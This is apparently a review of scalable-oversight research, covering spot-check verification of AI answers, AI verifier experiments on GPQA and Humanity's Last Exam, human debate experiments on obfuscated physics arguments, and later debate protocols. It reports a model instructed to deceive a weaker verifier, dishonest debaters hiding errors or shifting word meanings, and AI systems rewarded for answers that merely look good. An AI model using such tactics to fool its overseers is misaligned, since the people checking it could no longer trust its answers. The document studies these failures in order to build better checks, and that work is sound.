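Suppose, for illustration, that a schedule has ten requirements and the organiser draws one at random in each of 29 rounds, with repeats allowed. Suppose also that her mistakes only ever lead her to reject. A schedule with one conflict passes each round with probability 0.9, so it passes all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent. If the AI system answers adequately 99 per cent of the time and she checks correctly 97 per cent of the time, a correct schedule is guaranteed about a 96 per cent chance of passing each round, but only about a 31 per cent chance of passing all 29.

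| Rounds | Chance that a schedule with one conflict survives | Guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 67% |
| 20 | 12% | 44% |
| 29 | 5% | 31% |
| 44 | 1% | 17% |

The assumption about slips makes little difference here. If a slip could also let a conflict through, q̄ would be 0.903 and she would need 30 rounds instead of 29.

Each added check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the organiser wants at most 5 per cent false acceptance, she needs at least 29 rounds. If she also wants a guarantee of accepting at least 80 per cent of correct schedules, she can run at most five. To meet both demands, she and the AI system would together have to get through each round correctly about 99.2 per cent of the time. With 29 rounds, she is guaranteed to accept only 31 per cent of correct schedules,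 though the true figure may be higher, for instance if some of her slips do no harm. She could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and still reject more than two thirds of the correct schedules she sees, so a rejection would be very weak evidence that a schedule is wrong.

With only ten requirements, she would do better to check each one once. She would then pass a correct schedule at least 67 per cent of the time, and she would miss a single conflict only if she made a mistake when checking the affected requirement, which happens at most 3 per cent of the time. Random draws are an inefficient way to find a single conflict, because catching it with 95 per cent probability takes about three times as many draws as there are requirements, even when the list is long.

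Zhang and colleagues describe a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90 per cent of the time. She needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5 per cent threshold. If she draws only a fifth of her questions at random and the rest follow the conversation, she needs 1,663 passed checks, and her guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁷⁷. If she were limited to 20 rounds, she would reject every schedule and so never accept an incorrect one.

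Spot checks save work when a false claim fails in many places. If a schedule failed half of its ten requirements, it would pass five random checks only about 3 per cent of the time.

### When small checks beat one reading of the whole

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized test for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, where a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Instead of multiplying A by B, the person checking the claim picks a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is right, the two results always agree. If a single entry in C is wrong, they differ half the time.

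If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), their product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose the AI system's answer, C, has a 5 in place of the 3. When t is (1, 1), A(Bt) is (3, 7) but Ct is (3, 9), which reveals the error. When t is (1, 0), both are (2, 4), and the test misses it. The wrong entry matters only when the second number in t is 1, which happens half the time. For matrices of any size, the test catches a wrong C with probability at least one half, and each new t is another chance to catch it.

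Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of using 120 units of effort to check a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices. The reviewer wants to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact check, but in this example she is guaranteed to do it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time. A false claim could get through the other 6.2 per cent of the time, which is over her 5 per cent limit. If she instead runs five of Freivalds's checks with 24 units of effort each, she accepts at most 3.3 per cent of false claims and at least 91.1 per cent of true ones, which meets both targets. With four checks she could accept too many false claims, and with six she could reject too many true ones.

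Splitting the review has costs. Each check gets less effort, and a true claim has more places to fail. Each of the five small checks therefore has to be about 98.9 per cent reliable, while direct multiplication would need only 95 per cent. In their model, the small checks win if each one puts so much less load on the reviewer that this makes up for the costs. They put the chance of a correct check at

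c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)),

where e is the effort she spends, ξ is her expertise, and ℓ is the load, meaning how much she has to read and keep in mind. The function f does not fall as effort or expertise grows, and r does not fall as expertise grows. A larger r makes load matter less, so an expert may gain nothing from splitting the work.

Almost all of these quantities are assumptions. The algebra proves that a check catches a wrong product at least half the time, but nobody measured the loads, the effect of effort, or the 99 per cent chance that the AI system answers adequately. Zhang and colleagues set the load of direct multiplication at 0.20 and that of each small check at 0.010 to 0.014. If the load of direct multiplication were 0.10, it would meet both targets too, with 3.4 per cent false acceptance and 96.6 per cent true acceptance.

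They may have set the load of a small check too low. A small check takes 2,340 arithmetic operations, 15 per cent of the 15,600 needed for direct multiplication, but they assume that its load is only 5 to 7 per cent as great. If load were proportional to arithmetic, and direct multiplication still had a load of 0.20, each small check would have a load of 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 that the five-check review can tolerate. They acknowledge that counting operations does not measure load and that they have not tested whether people can carry out these checks reliably. The load also depends on how the AI system presents its work, and developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check.

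### AI verifiers on exam questions

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried a looser version that they call prover-verifier deliberation, with AI models in both roles. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the subclaim it finds most suspicious, usually for up to 12 turns. The researchers then check whether answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed are correct more often than the rest.

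The verifier does not draw subclaims at random or add up evidence, and it may accept without asking anything, so neither theorem applies. The simulations test how well checking works when a model decides for itself what to challenge instead of following prescribed checks.

The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many academic subjects. The last two columns of the table count only cases where the prover's first answer was accepted without a change.

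| Test | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
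| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was a good sign that an answer was correct. Flash-Lite's acceptance added little, because nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were correct anyway, and the difference of 6.6 points could be due to chance. All three verifiers also failed to accept many correct answers, from a third for Haiku to almost half for GPT-5.4-mini.

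The exact figures for Sonnet and Haiku deserve some caution because reports differ. The table follows Zhang and colleagues, who find that Haiku accepted 55 per cent of the answers and that 93.5 per cent of these were correct. Sedoc and colleagues report 77 per cent and 84.2 per cent for the same pair, or 65 per cent and 89.9 per cent with a stricter prompt that made Haiku issue at least one challenge before accepting. They got better results than with the stricter prompt by asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only the unanimous answers. This kept 72 per cent of the questions, and 91.5 per cent of those answers were correct. The two methods make partly different mistakes, since Haiku had declined to accept eight of twelve unanimous answers that were wrong.

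Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the rate for Sonnet's honest mistakes, of which Haiku accepted 7 of 47, perhaps because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, which are likely to be hard for Haiku too. The experiment covers only two ways of deceiving, whereas Theorem 1 requires a limit that holds for all of them.

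Haiku's verdict stopped being informative on Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones, so an answer it accepted was, if anything, less likely to be correct than one it did not accept, though the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it vaguely recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate. The later paper treats this only as a possible explanation, because the researchers did not establish what Haiku had checked before accepting. If it is right, Haiku did the opposite of what a judge should do with an argument she cannot examine. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with GPT-5.5's answers, but 41 per cent of those it accepted were still wrong.

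Sedoc and colleagues conclude that such a collapse warns users that a verifier has reached the limit of its competence, even when they don't have the correct answers. This seems mistaken, because they detected the collapse by comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the rest, which requires knowing which answers are correct. Haiku still accepted nearly a third of Sonnet's answers on the harder exam, and a user could not have told from those acceptances that they were no longer evidence of correctness.

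## Human debates on physics questions: wrong arguments with no findable error

When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed Sonnet's answers, no opponent pointed it to the faulty subclaims. Debate provides an opponent, and the people who proposed it hoped that two equally able debaters would lead a judge to whichever step was wrong, however large the argument. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues tested this with human debaters and judges. They encountered wrong arguments whose error neither debater could find, and called these obfuscated arguments.

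### Debating about an ice cube

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics question well debated it before a judge who did not. The honest debater defended the correct answer and had to be truthful throughout, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A physicist paid according to how good her answers look to a layperson has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones, and the researchers expected the same of an AI system rewarded in this way.

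The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the bubble weighs almost nothing, and the ice melts into the same weight of water.

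The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a small statistical one. At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the transcripts hurriedly. But the debates were still unreliable when able and motivated judges questioned the debaters directly and spent about an hour on the debate.

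*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes how they later screened judges. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could reason well but would still find the debate questions hard.

### Repairs to the rules

The researchers fixed several problems by changing the rules of the debate.

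- Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case, so each side now had to state a few short claims, and one disputed claim became the topic of the next round.
- A debater could make true claims that together suggested something false, so the opponent could also dispute whether the claims supported the answer.
- People can disagree about whether a loosely worded claim counts as true, so the debaters argued about which of two answers was better.
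- A debater could change what a word meant from one round to the next, so the opponent could cross-examine an earlier copy of that debater.
- A debater could return to the same question for ever, so choosing the next topic now cost a small part of the debater's score.
- If one debater gave a claim a 99.99 per cent chance and the other gave it the correct 98 per cent, the overconfident debater would win 98 times out of 100, so the researchers adopted a scoring rule that penalises misplaced certainty.

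A dishonest debater can evade cross-examination by changing what a term means. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. He could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if his opponent attacked the claim about displacement, or the ice and air together if she attacked the step from displacement to spilling.

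When the debater is an AI system, researchers can save a copy of it from the moment it made the claim, and the opponent can ask the copy which meaning it intended. The copy hasn't been shown which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick the meaning that escapes the attack. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks the part that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters went back and replayed a round when an answer surprised the other side. The researchers also devised a version in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the question.

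### Why a single line of argument might be enough

The whole argument for an answer may be far too large for anyone to read. Irving and colleagues picture it as a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate as one path through it. If both debaters always choose the branch that is best for them, the result of that one path is evidence about the whole tree.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Bob asks her to split the total, and she puts five between 1 and 10 and four between 11 and 20. Bob knows there are only four up to 10, so he picks that half. Alice splits that count again, and Bob keeps picking a part where she has counted too many, until she is left claiming that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check a few sums and divide 9 by 3. If Alice had counted the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, the debate would take about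 100 rounds, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result generalises this. Their polynomial-time judge takes at most some fixed power of the question's length n in steps, such as n³. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. By a standard theorem, anyone can rewrite such a problem as a game of alternating moves:

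∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

This formula means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H reads the question q and the finished exchange and rules for Alice. Alice can always win if the correct answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no, so the winner of a perfectly played debate reveals the answer.

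Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice names the lemma she says is the first mistake, Bob explains why it follows from earlier results, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may be able to check this inference without understanding the words in it. For example, if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words.

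Cross-examination extends the theoretical result. Some calculations pass through intermediate states too large for the transcript, so a dishonest debater can only describe them vaguely, and can then interpret the description one way when defending the step before it and another way when defending the step after. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater about any single detail of the state. Barnes and colleagues report that debate can then decide every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

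Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know where the first mistake in the long proof is, and Bob has to know how many primes each range contains. If Bob has looked up the correct total but can only estimate the count in each half, he knows that Alice is wrong but not which half to pick. Suppose an argument has eight errors spread evenly over its branches, and Bob has to guess which branch to open. Each guess puts about half of the remaining errors out of reach, so after three guesses about one should be left, and he will probably lose that one soon.

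Irving and colleagues offered the PSPACE result as an analogy and did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in the class. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever ways of representing a problem would make up for the debaters' limited computing power, but they now think this was too optimistic. They write that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, the judge can only trust conclusions in the class MA ("Merlin–Arthur"). In MA, one party supplies a complete proof of manageable length and the judge checks it, optionally using random choices. Apart from the random choices, this is NP, so debate would add little to what the judge can already do by checking single answers.

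### RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself.

The honest debater applies a test showing that the number is composite, which means that it has such factors, and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies that the test identifies composite numbers correctly. Tests like this do not have to find the factors. For example, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime.

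The dishonest debater also argues in two steps that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to find the factors. The debaters could keep halving the range until they reached a single number, which the judge could test by division. This would take about 2,000 rounds, and an honest debater guessing which half to choose each time would have practically no chance of ending at a factor.

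The dishonest debater can also claim that one step of the honest argument must be wrong, though he cannot tell which. The judge then hears the same objection to both arguments. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Under the 2019 rules, the judge had to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. This let the dishonest debater win with his claims about X. But if the judge rejected every argument that the opponent said had a hidden flaw, without showing one, the honest debater could not win with the primality test either.

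Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody can find a mistake, the proof is probably correct, but failing to find a factor shows very little. The judge could also refuse to consider arguments like the dishonest one. One reader asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest proof. The judge probably could in this example, since Barnes agreed in an interview with Filan (2021) that the proof would not be very long.

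### Thirty nodes and a four-point disagreement

The physics debates worried the researchers more. Barnes once played both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid at the same height has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would have higher pressure and its water would squirt further. In her honest role, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the faulty step.

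She could have relied on the perpetual-motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more compelling, but the researchers wanted the judge to settle a debate by examining one small claim. They expected this to work better in unfamiliar fields than weighing two large arguments.

Barnes and Christiano believe that for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument that is hard to distinguish from an honest one. They drew such arguments as trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. An argument fails if any of these implications does not hold, or if any dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. They found no easy way to locate the flaw without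 examining every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

For comparison, they drew partial trees for honest arguments, and these were also long and fragile. One tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. Another, for a question called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes with only one branch followed to its end. The honest side would probably have lost that debate if the judge had ruled on one particular node, and would have had to restructure part of the argument.

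The debaters also disagreed very little about the leaves, the claims at the ends of the branches. In the 30-node example, the largest disagreement was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To rule for the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

The scoring rule helps to explain why the judge needs so much confidence. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9 per cent and the dishonest debater gives it 96 per cent, and each scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. By the judge's lights, the two have the same expected score when her own confidence p satisfies

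p × ln(0.999 / 0.96) = (1 − p) × ln(0.04 / 0.001),

which gives a p of about 98.9 per cent. A judge who is only 95 per cent sure would therefore favour the dishonest debater, even though she correctly thinks that the claim is very probably true.

### Correct arguments that look the same

Suppose a judge faces an argument with 1,000 steps. She thinks it is equally likely to contain no errors or exactly one, and she checks 20 steps at random. If there is an error, she will miss it 98 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing wrong, her confidence in the argument should rise only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The debaters do not help her much, because one argues that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument and the other argues that it is too high.

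Suppose the judge hears 100 such arguments, of which 60 are correct. If she rejects them all, she avoids accepting 40 wrong ones but also rejects 60 correct ones. If she checked 20 steps of each, she would find an error in fewer than one of the 40 wrong arguments, on average.

Rejecting them all is probably the right policy if accepting a falsehood is much worse than rejecting a truth. It is also safer when her verdicts train the debaters, because accepting such arguments would reward a dishonest debater for producing more of them. But each of the 60 rejections is still an error, and an honest debater with no better argument cannot win.

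Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for such a search to find a single error, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. Debate might still help people check arguments they could not understand unaided, but those arguments might have to be small relative to the computation used to train the AI system.

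Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions are not backed by arguments that a layperson can verify step by step. Experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of an answer without being able to write out such an argument in a reasonable time. They reason compactly, using concepts they may trust because of long experience, and they cannot easily turn that experience into steps. An honest debater may therefore have to give the judge an argument quite different from the one that convinced the debater.

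### When the honest side could find any flaw

Barnes and Christiano single out a case in which the debaters understand the long argument well enough to find any flaw in it. If the judge knew this, the dishonest debater's failure to name a flaw would be strong evidence that the argument is correct. But she does not know it, and the honest debater cannot convince her of it.

The honest debater may, for example, sense an error because they have seen many similar arguments, but be unable to turn this intuition into steps that the judge can check. The judge cannot tell this case from one in which the argument is wrong and neither debater can find the error.

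Suppose a judge is initially 50 per cent confident that an argument is correct, and the opponent names no flaw. If she knew that the opponent would find an existing flaw 99 per cent of the time, her confidence should rise to 99 per cent. If she knew that the opponent would find one only 10 per cent of the time, it should rise to 53 per cent. If she considers these two possibilities equally likely, whether or not the argument is correct, it should rise to about 69 per cent. If she needs to be 95 per cent sure, she would then be right not to accept the argument, even though it is sound and the debaters can check it.

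The judge lacks knowledge about the debaters rather than about physics. Barnes told Filan that a debate transcript does not have to convince the judge by itself. It is convincing only if she assumes that the unchallenged claims were correct, which is reasonable only if the debaters would have noticed the wrong ones. Planting errors in correct arguments and counting how often the debaters find them would give her some evidence of this, but only if a dishonest debater's errors are no harder to find than the planted ones.

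### Objections and the strength of the evidence

In the comments on *Debate update*, one reader proposed that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. One of the authors agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be cleaner, but be unable to justify this in a debate. The author thought debate probably works much less well for knowledge from finding patterns in data than for knowledge from step-by-step reasoning.

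The same reader wondered whether the finding was specific to physics. The reply did not settle this, but it clarified that only the judge has to find an obfuscated argument unsuspicious. The experts may well find it suspicious, as long as they can't explain why. Barnes similarly told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. If she is right, the problem should be worse in fields the judge knows less about, whether in physics or not.

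Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's text. The author replied that this works and is close to how they would probably run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out in full, so using it means giving up the hope of judging enormous arguments by following one path through them.

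The experimental evidence is fairly limited. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not robustly shown that people can reliably make such arguments. They had written some, reviewed them, and judged that someone could become good at writing them with practice. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the author answered that the researchers had not tested this systematically. An outside physicist might have found some of the errors quickly.

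Irving and others had already pointed out that debate may fail when perfect play requires too much computation. Barnes and Christiano add only that this happens in ordinary-language debates, where a dishonest debater can often cause it. The theoretical problem therefore does not depend on their experiments, but estimates of how often it would arise in practice do. Barnes thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped, and later researchers designed rules specifically to deal with it.

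## Debate rules that turn away fragile arguments

After the physics debates, theorists tried to write rules under which a dishonest debater gains nothing from an obfuscated argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed such rules in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Each set defeats obfuscation but also excludes some correct arguments. The 2023 rules exclude arguments that are too long to write out in full. The later rules allow much longer arguments, but exclude those in which one small error could overturn the conclusion.

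### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from the problem of training a language model to draft contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having lawyers read every practice draft in full would be far too expensive. The paper's solution, in its simplest form, has three steps.

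1. Alice gives an answer and writes out the whole argument for it, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Where a step depends on human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. A person judges that step and nothing else. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and identifying those studies takes human judgment. Suppose the review involves 400 such judgments. Bob checks them all and objects to number 212, so an expert has to read only that study.

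The debaters can consult their own predictions of human judgment as often as they like. Only questions to actual people are treated as scarce, and their number stays fixed however long the argument is. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The PSPACE result for the original debate game limited only the judge's work.

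People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgments as partly random. Alice then predicts how likely a person is to approve a step, and Bob can dispute her estimate. The judge tests the estimate by asking for several human judgments of that step. In this version, the honest debater wins with high probability instead of always. The team checked the main theorem for this version in the proof assistant Lean.

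These rules prevent obfuscation because Alice cannot hide a wrong step inside a summary. If she claimed that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out every division, and she would never finish. If she does finish a wrong argument, Bob can read it step by step until he finds the error.

The drawback of these rules is that they can require very long arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that AI reasoning can be translated into steps that people can judge, because human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and that on a widely held hypothesis the translation is only polynomially longer. But polynomial growth can still make an argument impractically long. If translation squares the number of steps, an argument of a million steps becomes one of a trillion. An AI system may also have learned a rule of thumb from its entire training data, and justifying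 that rule from scratch might take an argument as long as the data.

Alice could write a compressed argument and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the compressed argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. For this to work, Bob must know which compressed step is wrong, and in an obfuscated argument he does not.

The post considers letting Bob expose Alice's ignorance with a problem whose answer he has planted. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. A wrong answer would show that Alice cannot be trusted on such questions. But the planted problem must look just like the real one, and the post describes a cryptographic problem for which making such a lookalike is infeasible. A reader pointed out that the copy of Alice could also just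 say "I don't know". The reply said that the researchers did not know how to make this idea work but had a better protocol coming.

### Making Alice find Bob's mistake

In older forms of debate, Bob loses if he cannot find the flaw in Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the difficult task to Alice instead. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong.

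1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that her answer is right. She gets a small starting reward with that probability.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a rule fixed in advance turns the labels into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
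4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim.
5. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor from one round to the next.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob knows from another source, such as a primality test, that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the zero he gave the claim, because the claim fails if even one subclaim is false.

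Alice now has to choose a subclaim and bet that 90 per cent is too low or too high. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. To profit, she would have to know something about where the error is. Under the older rules, Bob lost because neither side could find the error, but now that keeps Alice from profiting.

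Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works generally. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can produce estimates that she cannot profitably tell from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates, which nobody could actually do because each correction requires knowing the right answers. It therefore shows that such a Bob exists, but not whether training would find him. Bob also has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹, so Alice may use only a few subclaims at each level.

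The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge cannot use it to tell which debater is right about a particular one. Under the guarantee, Alice's average payoff will be low if she often gives wrong answers, so training should push her towards right ones. Bob's winning strategy also depends on the strategy Alice has chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, to give him time to adapt.

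### How a correct argument can lose

Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob is the dishonest one. He can give the same estimates as before, of zero for the main claim and 90 per cent for each subclaim. He is then wrong by 100 percentage points on the main claim but by only ten on each subclaim. When Alice picks a subclaim, she can have him penalised only for those ten points. If she splits it into ten again, he can spread his error over the new subclaims and be wrong by only one point on each.

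The rising stakes are supposed to make up for this. But if Bob's error shrinks tenfold at each level and the stakes grow only fourfold, he loses less at the end than he gained at the start. He can therefore beat a correct argument by claiming that it contains an error without ever saying where. The physics debaters could make the same objection to a sound argument, and the judge could not tell whether it was justified.

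To protect an honest Alice, the protocol requires her argument to be stable. In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if, for any small ε, errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims lead to an error of at most ρε in his probability for the main claim. The argument with ten necessary subclaims has a ρ of 10, because errors of ten points on the subclaims allow an error of 100 points on the main claim. If Alice's argument stays within the chosen limit for ρ at every level, and she can answer every subclaim, she is guaranteed a minimum average payoff whatever Bob does. Bob can defeat a false claim even when the argument for it is unstable, so instability may cause a true claim to be rejected but does not help Alice win with a false one.

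Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the overall result holds. If the result depends on one study out of forty, they report it with much less confidence.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained an error. A July 2026 revision corrected it by using marginal instead of conditional probabilities. In the first version, Bob gave his probabilities one at a time, and each could depend on the random labels drawn for earlier subclaims. Alice could then challenge one of these conditional probabilities.

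In the example with one hidden error, suppose the draw labels the first nine subclaims true. Bob has said that exactly one is false, so he must then say that the tenth is certainly false. But the labels are only random draws from his own estimates, and the tenth subclaim is still false only one time in ten. Alice can challenge his answer and expect to win, although she has no idea where the error is. Marginal probabilities prevent this because they do not depend on the draw. Bob's marginal probability that a subclaim is true is 90 per cent for all ten, including the last.

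The change also makes stability harder to achieve, because Bob can now make his errors occur together. For example, a main claim might have nine true subclaims, any five of which are enough to establish it. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the majority fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But he can instead say there is an 18 per cent chance that five of them, chosen at random, are all false. Each subclaim still has a 10 per cent chance of being false, but the majority fails 18 per cent of the time.

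### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob either object that Alice's argument is too fragile or choose a subclaim to examine. Its rules don't use Bob's probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into subclaims, and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her answer to the main question, she loses.
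2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the result is above an agreed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob chooses a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from his calculation, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
4. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

In one example, an AI system has written a paper in quantitative social science and has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

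If she is wrong about the assumption, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding one that does not is at least about 26 per cent, which Li and colleagues round to one quarter. He does not have to read the literature or know which papers are bad.

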